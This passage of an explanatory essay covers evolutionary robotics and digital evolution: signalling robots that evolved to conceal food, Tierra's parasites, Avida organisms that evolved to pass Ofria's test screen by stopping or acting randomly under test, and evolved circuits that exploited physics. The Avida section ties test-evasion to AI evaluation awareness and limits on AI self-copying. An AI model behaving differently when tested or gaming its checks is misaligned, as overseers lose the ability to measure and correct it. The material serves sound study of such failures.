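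The robots evolved in a physics simulator. Each run lasted 500 generations with a hundred colonies in each, which would have taken nearly a year of continuous driving in one real arena. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

### Who lived together and who reproduced

The experiment varied how related the robots in a colony were and whether the algorithm selected individuals or whole colonies. A colony consisted either of ten clones or of ten robots with different genomes, assigned at random. In some runs, the parents of the next generation were the 200 robots with the best individual scores out of the thousand. In others, the algorithm ranked the hundred colonies by average score and took every robot in the best twenty, including those with low individual scores.

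This gives four treatments. Floreano and colleagues ran each 20 times from new random genomes. For comparison, they ran a further set with the blue lamps disabled.

| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Where robots tended to light up | Colony score compared with disabled lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | At the food (12 runs) or at the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | At the food or, more weakly, at the poison | Higher |
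| Unrelated robots | Best colonies | At the food or, more weakly, at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Away from the food | Lower |

Even without lamps, robots in all four treatments evolved to drive to the food and stay there, and more than half found it within thirty seconds. According to Mitri's thesis, working lamps raised colony scores by 7.1 to 16.7 per cent in three treatments and lowered them by 4.7 per cent in the fourth.

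### Two codes among clones

The clones under colony selection evolved two codes. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up mainly near the food, and in all 12 they drove towards blue light. In the other 8 they lit up mainly near the poison, and in 7 of those they drove away from blue light. Either code helps a robot choose between two red lights that look the same from a distance.

Colonies that used the food code did better, scoring 259.6 on average against 197.0 for colonies that signalled poison. Mitri gives the same results as 0.43 and 0.33, on a scale where 1 would mean that every robot fed for the whole trial. Since only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at a time, no colony could average more than about 0.8. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the food code did better because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds. The blue lamps also remained visible when feeding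 robots blocked the red light of the food.

None of the colonies with the poorer code changed to the better one over the last 200 generations. To change, a colony would have to alter both its signal and its response at the same time, because either change alone lowers the score. Suppose a mutation makes poison-signalling robots light up at the food instead. All ten clones carry the mutation but still flee from blue light, so each robot that finds the food drives the others away from it. If a mutation changes only the response, the robots head for the blue lights at the poison.

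That could take a long time. If one new genome in a thousand reversed the signal and one in a thousand reversed the response (both rates are invented), one in a million would reverse both. A run with clones produced a hundred new genomes per generation, or 20,000 in 200 generations, so it would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing even one genome with both changes.

Robots that rarely use a signalling code can switch to another more easily, because they have less benefit to lose during the change. Among robots that signalled poison, clones under colony selection had their lamps on 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3 per cent for clones under individual selection and 24.0 per cent for unrelated robots under colony selection. In the latter two treatments, four runs did change from signalling poison to signalling food during the last 200 generations.

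The experimenters specified neither code. The same fitness function and breeding scheme produced blue for food in one run and blue for poison in another, and only observation could show which code a colony used. Neither code was a fitness exploit, since the robots fed better and feeding was what the experimenters wanted.

### Hamilton's rule

Signalling at the food brings rivals to the signaller. The British biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when evolution favours such costly help. His rule, which can be derived from Price's equation, is that a helpful behaviour spreads when

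rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to those it helps, and r their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipients are than other members of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings and 0 for individuals picked at random. Robots in an "unrelated" colony may still have many weights in common after hundreds of generations, but no more than they share with robots in other colonies.

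Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 20 points through crowding, while its nine companions gain 10 points each, or 90 altogether. Among clones, relatedness (r) is 1, so the genome that loses the 20 points also gains the 90, for a net gain of 70. Among unrelated robots r is 0, so the signaller's genome loses 20 points and the 90 go to its competitors. With these numbers, signalling should spread when r is above 20/90, or about 0.22.

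Under colony selection, all ten members of a winning colony become parents whatever their own scores, so a signaller loses nothing by feeding less than its companions. Selection depends on the colony's total, which signalling raises by 70. This is why honest signals evolved in that treatment even among unrelated robots.

Floreano and colleagues did not measure b and c for their lamps, so although the rule accounts for the direction of their results, they could not have used it to predict the relatedness at which honest signalling would break down. Biologists face the same problem with animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that the rule has had few empirical tests, particularly among vertebrates that raise young cooperatively.

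Researchers can set the costs and benefits directly in a simulation. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) put eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items to push to a white wall. Whenever a robot delivered an item, one output of its network determined whether it kept a reward of c or gave it up so that the other seven divided a reward of b. They tested five values of c/b at five levels of relatedness, running each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

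They got intermediate relatedness by mixing clones. A group with six copies of one genome and two robots of other types has a relatedness of 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54. A robot picked at random has a 6/8 chance of being one of the six, and a given companion then has a 5/7 chance of being its clone.

The results closely matched the rule, with sharing becoming common in every case where r exceeded c/b and staying rare where r was lower. Where r equalled c/b, sharing brought no net advantage or disadvantage, so the proportion of items that robots gave away drifted to different levels in different populations, with an average close to the initial half. In the other cases, sharing never quite reached 0 or 100 per cent because mutation kept producing exceptions.

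Hamilton's rule held even though the robots' genomes violated two assumptions of his original derivation, that genes have small effects and that those effects simply add up. A single moderate mutation changed performance by more than 25 per cent in over 40 per cent of the robots tested, and its effect depended on the state of another gene in nearly 60 per cent. The experiment did satisfy a third assumption, because the experimenters had fixed the rewards so that the value of a shared item did not depend on how many other robots shared. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that costs and benefits in nature often do depend on that. In the lamp experiment, for example, the food source had room for only eight robots, so a ninth gained little from being directed to it.

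The sharing robots also had a built-in output for altruism. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reviews another experiment from the same laboratory, in which helping required more than turning on an output. Robots could push small tokens alone or join another robot to push a large one. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which benefited them most individually, while related robots evolved to give up some individual benefit and cooperate on the large ones.

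Mitri's thesis applies the rule to light signals. She repeated the signalling experiment with colonies of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, always selecting individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the better their lights indicated the direction of the food and the more points they scored. When she made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on the score, so the lights were responsible for the difference. The total amount of light was about the same at every level of relatedness, so counting flashes would not have shown which colonies signalled honestly.

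### How a random light became a cue, and perhaps a lure

The rule predicts that unrelated robots under individual selection should not help each other find food. In all 20 runs, the robots evolved to light up away from the food, which fits this prediction. But in 17 of those runs they still tended to drive towards blue light, which seems a poor strategy when the lights are away from the food.

Floreano and colleagues suggested a history that would explain both facts. In the first generations the genomes are random, and robots flash regardless of where they are. Selection soon favours robots that find the food and stay there. Once several robots have gathered at the food, their random flashing makes that spot bluer than the rest of the arena. If six of ten robots are feeding and every robot has its lamp on half the time, an average of three lights are on at the food and two are scattered over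 the rest of the floor.

The light is then what biologists call a cue, something that informs others although it did not evolve to do so. Robots that turn towards blue find the food sooner, and their genomes spread. Once they have spread, a feeding robot with its lamp on attracts competitors, so selection favours robots that turn their lamps off at the food. A robot that lights up elsewhere may lure competitors away from the food, and in this account selection favours that too.

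On this account, the attraction to blue is left over from a time when blue was a good guide. Floreano and colleagues found two results that support this. When they forced robots to flash at random throughout, attraction to blue light evolved. When the robots' genomes controlled the lamp, that attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light no longer helped.

Colonies with lamps then did worse than colonies without them. Each genome that gave a robot a small advantage over its companions spread, but once every robot carried such genomes, the advantage cancelled out and the robots were left misreading each other's lights. This could happen without any robot intending it or gaining from it in the long run.

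Scores rose steeply over 500 generations in this treatment, as they did in the others, so an engineer looking only at the scores would have thought it a success. Only a comparison with the runs in which the lamps were disabled revealed the loss.

### Hiding information, and why some always leaked

Two years later the group examined the troublesome treatment on its own in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). To test the claim about cues, they first made unrelated robots flash at random, each with its lamp on half the time, and let only the rest of their behaviour evolve. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth the robots were approaching the light.

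To measure how much the light gave away, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue in each, and recorded how often the food lay in the bluest quarter, the second bluest and so on, until the robot reached it. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

When blue light is unrelated to the food's location, each share is a quarter, H is ln 4 and I is 0. When the food is always in the bluest quarter, H is 0 and I is 1.

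In the second experiment the robots' genomes also controlled the lamp. Information rose quickly as robots gathered at the food, and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. That is a modest amount, which would result, for example, if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. But it was enough to attract a crowd, and selection began to favour robots that lit up less. Lighting declined most near the food, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up there than at the poison. Information had by then fallen well below its level in the random-light experiment.

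It never fell to zero, however, and the robots went on approaching blue light slightly more often than they avoided it, up to generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between lighting up and following the light. If the feeding robot loses 5 points to each competitor that follows its light, a robot with four followers loses 20 points by lighting up, and selection removes the genomes responsible. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it. Once a follower turns up only one time in ten, the average loss is only half a point, and selection against lighting up is very weak. Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food. After 50 to 100 generations, selection and mutation balanced each other.

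The direct evidence for this feedback is not strong. Selection against lighting up near the food should be strongest when the robots respond most to blue light. On average it was, but the correlation was only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

In a further test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation and crossover rates a hundredfold from generation 250 on. The robots then lit up a third less near the food, but their light still carried about as much information about where the food was. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots became better at finding the food, so more of them gathered beside it, which offset the drop in lighting. When a cue comes from the presence of feeding robots, they cannot remove it entirely without either switching off their lights or giving up the food.

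Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations across all runs, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light on balance, and a little over a third approached it at more than twice the average rate. The robots did not share a single evolved strategy, so examining only the best one would not have shown how the rest behaved.

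In her thesis, Mitri also tries to explain why the lamps lowered colony scores. She attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, against 0.29 for the best group. These robots can't account for the whole loss, because if all the others scored 0.29, the average would fall by only about 2 per cent, less than half of the 4.7 per cent she reports. Either the other robots also lost a little by following or fleeing lights, or something else about the lamps made foraging harder.

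A later paper, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, tested whether robots would evolve to help each other. The robots foraged in pairs, either with a clone or with a random partner. Helping became common among the clones in all ten simulations. Robots with random partners helped less often than they did by chance when the partner was made invisible. They had evolved to avoid helping, much as the feeding robots had evolved to turn off their lights.

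### What newspapers and magazines made of it

Both studies attracted press coverage, most of it about robots that lie. According to MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive*, members of a clan sometimes blinked their lights far from the food to draw away strangers whom the researchers had introduced. The 2007 experiment introduced no strangers. Each colony consisted entirely of clones, which signalled honestly, or entirely of unrelated robots. Misleading lights appeared only in colonies of unrelated robots, so the article nearly reverses the finding about kinship.

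Abrams, in *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, describes "cheater" robots that passed off poison as food and then ate in the dark. The paper reports robots that lit up away from the food and others that approached the light, but it does not report any robot carrying out that sequence. Abrams also describes heroes that signalled danger and died to save the others. Robots in the arena lost points at the poison but did not die, and a clone that lit up there was helping nine copies of its own genome.

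Some of this came from the researchers. Floreano and colleagues called the strategy deceptive, and Floreano told Abrams that a robot that eats poison dies, and compared the signallers to an animal that warns others of a predator and gets eaten. *Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer, 2007) stays much closer to the research, making clear that evolution took place in simulation and that the explanation of the lure was speculative. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) reports the second study accurately, but mostly describes concealment, despite its headline. There is also a story that some of the robots hid behind the food, but neither the 2007 paper nor the 2009 one describes that.

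### Whether thirty weights can deceive

In everyday use, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, which these controllers could not do. They had no input that indicated what another robot had seen, no way to represent what that robot would do next, and a memory that faded within a few seconds. A robot stayed dark at the food because ten numbers multiplied by its sensor readings added up to less than zero.

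Biologists define deception by its function, without requiring intention. Great tits give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from food, and one can call this deceptive without knowing what goes on in the bird's mind. Mitri's thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it harms those who receive it. This definition depends only on the signal's effect and evolutionary history, so even a network with thirty weights can meet it.

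It is not clear whether these robots met it. The 2007 analysis measured a robot's strategy as the share of time its lamp was on near the food minus the share near the poison. A robot that is lit half the time at the poison and a tenth of the time at the food scores −0.4. The score is the same whether the robot evolved to light up more at the poison, which would be a lure, or less at the food, which would be concealment. The 2009 experiment tracked the lamps from the start. Robots in the first generations lit up half the time everywhere, and later generations lit up less, with the largest drop at the food.

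The receivers' scores also suggest that the lights were not mainly leading them astray, since the robots that did best in the thesis were slightly attracted to blue light. Neither study measured whether a robot gained by lighting up far from the food. Mitri therefore withdraws the stronger claim and writes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their lights. The evidence for concealment is good. Robots may also have used their lights to lure others away from the food, but nobody has confirmed this.

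The difference between false signals and concealment matters to an engineer who breeds robots to work as a team. An observer can catch a false signal by checking the light against the location of the food. Concealment is harder to detect, because a dark robot at the food looks the same whether it is hiding the food or never evolved to signal. Mitri and colleagues could tell which had happened because they had records of earlier generations, in which robots at the food had their lamps on half the time.

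Selection for concealment was foreseeable. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had argued in 1978 that individuals who mislead others would spread through a population of honest signallers, and Hamilton's rule was older still. The remedy, building the team from clones or selecting whole teams, was also known, and it worked in the same experiment. The argument depends on whose score a behaviour improves, not on mutation, so it should also apply to robots that learn by reinforcement learning and are rewarded individually, though none of these experiments included any. The theory did not predict what form the behaviour would take. Floreano and colleagues had expected unrelated robots to avoid the blue light, and they needed a second set of experiments to find out why most did not.

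## Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

A digital organism is a program that copies itself, whereas an algorithm copied the signalling robots' genomes. When a processor runs the program, its instructions write a second copy into memory, and copying errors supply the mutations. In an ecosystem with no fitness function, these programs compete for processor time and memory.

Steen Rasmussen made an early, unsuccessful attempt to evolve programs in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a shared memory. He made the game's copy instruction faulty so that mutations would occur. Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida* that the programs soon began copying code into each other, until none could reproduce properly. Tom Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, had more success in 1990 with a system called Tierra.

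### Finding code by its pattern

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treats processor time as the organisms' energy and memory as their living space. Tierra's memory usually held 60,000 instructions, and programs took short turns on the processor. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though errors moved a program up the queue for deletion. A program could write only in its own block of memory and one reserved for its offspring, which prevented the collapse that Rasmussen had seen. But it could read and even run any other program's code.

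Ray simulated the whole computer in software, partly so that evolved programs could not spread as viruses on real machines. This also let him design a machine language whose programs could survive mutation. Ordinary machine code refers to its own parts by address, as in "jump to instruction 312". If a mutation inserts an instruction before number 312, the jump lands in the wrong place.

Tierra uses short patterns called templates to direct jumps. Two of its 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing except form these patterns. When a program executes a jump followed by 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. Ray borrowed the idea from biology, where molecules with complementary shapes bind to each other.

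He wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions, 48 of which were template marks. It located the patterns at its own beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. Then it reserved a block of that length and called its copying routine, which began with the pattern 1100 and copied one instruction at a time. Finally, the offspring received its own processor.

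If a template is missing from a program's own code, the system keeps searching and may find it in a neighbouring program.

### Parasites, and what evolved in response

One mutation was enough to produce a parasite. If the third mark of 1100 changes from 0 to 1, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of a program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but if it is beside a complete program, its call for the pattern 1100 finds that program's routine, which copies the 45 instructions and then returns control.

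The parasite reproduces sooner than its host because it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. It competes with the host but does not harm it directly. Parasites cannot take over completely, because they need a host within the search range, which Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the deletion queue, and the hosts recover.

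Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop, and programs that resisted them evolved later. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite among certain 79-instruction programs, it soon died out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live among them, but 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine continued into the hyper-parasite's code for measuring itself instead of returning control. That code replaced the address and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so from then on the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

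Most of the remaining programs were closely related. Ray notes that such conditions favour cooperation, which agrees with Hamilton's rule. Programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like them. To begin a new copy, such a program jumped to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, ran past that end and arrived at its own beginning. Sharing patterns this way helped it use shorter templates. Then cheats of 27 instructions evolved. A cheat between two cooperating programs intercepted the processor as it passed from one to the other and loaded its own address and length, so the next program copied the cheat.

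According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies evolved the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

Nobody scored these programs, but Ray's settings influenced what evolved. When every program got turns of the same length, short programs had the advantage, and many small parasites evolved. When longer programs got proportionally longer turns, populations stayed near the original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then changed abruptly to lengths of about 400 to 800. So the designer of an ecosystem has some control over the result, but less than a breeder has. Ray quotes another researcher, Cariani, who warned that devices that evolve their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours.

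### Paying organisms to do arithmetic

In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami tried to make Tierra's organisms solve problems he had chosen. He gave them numbers and awarded extra processor time to any organism that output the sum of two inputs. If the addition took less time than the bonus provided, the organism could use the rest to copy itself. Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him in 1993 to build Avida, a new system based on this principle.

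Selection in Avida is therefore partly artificial and partly natural. People decide which tasks earn extra processor time, but the organisms copy themselves and no fitness function chooses the parents. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* describes a typical set-up in which all organisms start with the same rate of processor time, and each rewarded operation an organism performs raises its rate. Each new offspring replaces a random member of the population.

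The tasks are usually logical operations on pairs of 32-bit numbers. For example, NAND gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and 1 everywhere else, so the four-bit inputs 1100 and 1010 give 0111. Harder operations can evolve from easier ones. Discover (2005) reports an experiment in which the hardest, a bit-by-bit test of whether two numbers are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved when the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler operations.

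### Ofria's screen

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. A lineage can do well under those conditions by performing more tasks, which lets it copy itself faster. It can also become robust, meaning a random mutation is less likely to damage its offspring. Ofria wanted to study robustness by itself, so he had to prevent the copying rate from improving.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Avida paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. This kind of intervention is possible only with digital organisms. Ofria and Wilke describe a similar experiment that reversed every neutral mutation and left the helpful and harmful ones alone.

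At first copying rates stayed constant, as Ofria expected. Then they began to rise. He eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test, whereas the numbers in the normal environment varied at random. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test numbers. Avida kept them because they appeared not to reproduce in the test, even though they reproduced faster in the population than their ancestors had.

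Even a short, simple program can do this. Fortuna (2022), in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, lists Avida instructions that change what runs next depending on the numbers in the processor. One skips the following instruction if two stored numbers are equal. If the copying loop needs the skipped instruction, the organism will fail to reproduce on one input and reproduce normally on others. Fortuna sampled genomes at random, without a screen like Ofria's, and found that the same genome often performed different operations when it received different numbers, so mutation had plenty of such behaviour to start from.

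Stopping on the test numbers also puts an organism at almost no disadvantage in the normal environment. A random 32-bit number matches one particular value about once in 4.3 billion draws, so an organism that stops only on an exact match will almost never stop there.

The organisms must have evolved to stop during tests either before they evolved to copy faster or at the same time, because the screen would have deleted a fast mutant that did not stop. A mutation that only made an organism stop during tests would have been neutral, and the screen allowed neutral mutations. Any descendant could then evolve faster copying without being detected. The stopping would have spread along with the speed, as the blinking lamp spread with the exploit in the example of Price's equation.

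In Ofria's earlier account in Discover, the organisms instead stopped processing numbers during the test, with no indication that they stopped copying themselves. Stopping this processing would have been enough to pass, since an organism that performs no tasks earns no extra processor time and looks no faster than its parent. The published accounts do not settle whether the organisms stopped processing numbers, stopped copying themselves, or did both.

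### Passing the test by chance

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test from its inputs. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test.

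Avida's organisms could get this randomness from their inputs. For instance, a program that performs a task only when the first of two random numbers is larger than the second will do so about half the time, even though its instructions are deterministic.

Half the mutants still fail such a test, so it may seem surprising that the trait spreads. But the test happens once, when the mutation occurs, and the advantage continues in every later generation. Suppose that performing the task doubles an organism's copying rate. If it performs the task half the time, its lineage grows on average 1.5 times as fast as the others. Of 100 such mutants, 50 pass the test. Relative to organisms without the mutation, their descendants then number 75 after one generation and 112.5 after two, because

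0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125

So after two generations the lineage has made up its losses. After ten, the factor is almost 29.

Catching more of the mutants only delays this, because a single test removes a fixed share of them while their faster growth compounds. If they perform the task nine times in ten, the test removes 90 per cent of them, but the survivors' descendants grow 1.9 times as fast as the others. They are ahead after four generations, since 0.1 × 1.9⁴ is about 1.3, and after seven they have also overtaken the lineage that performs the task half the time.

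These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that later tests do not catch the descendants. Avida does not test exact copies, because they have no new mutation. It does test a copy with a further mutation, but compares it with a parent that already has the trait, so the copy may not count as an improvement.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and, as the experiment ran, deleting any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer pass by copying itself slowly on one occasion. If this method deletes every organism that performs the task before the organism can benefit, a lineage that performs it half the time loses half its members in each generation. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand would be left. Comparing each organism with its ancestors, not just its parent, should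 also catch an improvement that builds up over several small mutations.

### A test that decides who reproduces

Ofria intended the test to hold one variable constant, but its result determined which organisms stayed in the population, so the test became part of the environment in which they evolved. Suppose the same mutation doubles the copying rate of two organisms. One behaves the same way everywhere, so the test removes it. The other stops copying itself when it receives the test numbers, so it stays in the population and leaves twice as many offspring as before. Only the test creates this difference, so it selects for organisms that copy themselves quickly everywhere except in the test.

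Ofria's screen missed some fast organisms, and because it deleted the ones it caught, those it could not catch became more common. This goes further than the earlier argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that breeders who judge by tested behaviour tend to miss rare failures. The problem with Ofria's screen applies to any test whose result affects reproduction, including one meant to limit how fast AI systems copy themselves, but not to a test that only records the result, as long as nobody later uses the record to choose what to keep.

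Making the test resemble normal conditions helps keep organisms from telling the two apart, but the random performers show that this is not always enough. A researcher also has to test repeatedly or measure behaviour in the population itself. Ofria could do both because Avida gives complete access to every organism. A breeder who can observe candidates only during a short trial could not apply anything like his final fix.

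"Recognising" the test here means only that certain numbers sent the program down a different path. The organisms had no representation of a test or of Ofria, and could not have understood that being fast in the test would get them deleted. They stopped on the test numbers because Ofria's screen had deleted fast mutants that did not. Language models can also sometimes recognise an evaluation, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025, but they can draw on what they learned about tests from their training text.

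### How far one anecdote goes

The evidence for all this is a first-hand anecdote from Ofria, who co-wrote the collection with Lehman and colleagues and had told Discover much the same story thirteen years earlier. But neither account gives the number of populations he ran, how fast the copying rates rose, or which instructions made the organisms stop, so we can't tell whether this behaviour evolves nearly every time or evolved once in an unusual run.

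A controlled version would be straightforward, because Avida is free to download. Researchers could screen one set of populations with fixed inputs and a second set with random inputs. They could give a third set the fixed-input test but delete no organisms. If the explanation is right, organisms that stop on the test numbers should become common only in the first set. Researchers can also analyse the evolved programs one instruction at a time, which would show how the stopping works.

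Biologists could have foreseen the general result. Discover compares it to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Using fixed inputs was also a familiar kind of mistake, like the strict alternation of food and poison that let networks score perfectly without learning anything. The organisms' random performance was harder to foresee, because it evolved only after Ofria had corrected that mistake.

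## An evolved circuit that was hard to explain

Researchers can read an Avida organism one instruction at a time, because its processor is software and does only what its code specifies. A physical chip also has properties that don't appear in any program listing. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports an experiment at the University of Sussex in which Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip and scored its measured output, without using a simulator. He wanted evolution to be free to use whatever the silicon could do. The resulting circuit worked, but he could only partly explain how.

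### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory set the cells' functions and connections, so writing new bits produces a different circuit. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a logical function, or pass a signal across. The genome was the 1,800 memory bits that configured this corner, 18 for each cell. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any genome.

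The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, keeping its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied none of these parts, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a chain through all hundred cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while even the faster tone stays high for about 50 microseconds at a time.

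Each generation had 50 genomes. The algorithm kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank, using crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations per genome. To score a genome, the evaluator loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness was

F = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

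where S₁ and S₁₀ are the total readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than 1 per cent. That small difference closed off a fitness exploit. The instrument read the two tones slightly differently, so with equal constants a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored a little above zero, and evolution could not get past such circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored nothing. He had also tried checking only whether the output counted as high or low, but those experiments failed because small improvements earned no credit.

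The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed mostly high for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. Around generation 2,550, the output had shapes that would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

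The strange shapes appeared because the cells behave as logic gates only if the designer follows certain timing rules. Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output normally moves quickly to fully high or fully low. Designers time their signals so that they can ignore the values in between. Thompson's experiment did not enforce these rules, and the evolved circuit had many feedback loops that broke them.

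### Cells outside the apparent circuit

To find the working parts, Thompson first discarded every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then went back to the full circuit and used a program that clamped a random cell, holding its output at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. In the end, 32 cells remained that it could not clamp without harming performance.

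Some of these 32 cells had no path to the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Clamping one of these cells in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay. People retelling the story often exaggerate by claiming that the circuit stopped working without them. One cell at the bottom right was essential. Its own output went nowhere, but two working connections passed through it, so it was not entirely separate from the circuit.

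The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip was at 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing came from resistances, capacitances and delays, all of which change with temperature.

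When Thompson loaded the best genome into a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another genome from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley add in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, that the design did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same type either.

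### How far the analysis got

Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, spent months analysing the circuit. They found that its output changed only when the input wave fell from high to low. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output showed whether the preceding pulse had lasted 50 microseconds or 500. But they could find no activity in the circuit during the pulse itself. A high input forced the feedback loops into a fixed state almost at once, and power consumption fell to its resting level. A detector they built from two spare cells picked up no brief signals still circulating.

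Something other than the logic therefore kept a trace of the pulse's length. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy of the circuit they built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. They also traced the lineage back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its logic diagram was identical to its immediate predecessor's, which did not respond. The mutations between the two changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

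The two researchers' best guess was a stray capacitance, an unintended ability of some part of the chip to store charge, which slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. They could explain much of the rest. After each pulse, part of the circuit oscillated in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and other parts turned this into a steady output. The cells with no path to the output lay along the route of these signals and probably affected their delays. Gordon and Bentley confirm that some of the mechanisms were still unexplained when they wrote their review.

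### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell also built a board on which programmable switches could connect transistors in any combination. He used ten transistors and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Such circuits usually need a capacitor to set the timing, but he left it out. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that rewarding only the frequency and strength of an oscillation did not work, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, so that selection had something to act on at the start.

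Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and unsteady. These circuits appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

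A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's metal tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. Layzell had not intended either as a component. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

The radio was a fitness exploit that the reward for noise made possible. The radio waves were real, so it did not exploit a fault in the physics, as the simulated creatures did when they gained energy from calculation errors. It also could not have evolved in an ordinary circuit simulation. As Bird and Layzell point out, a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the programmer has included, and nobody would have thought to include a nearby computer.

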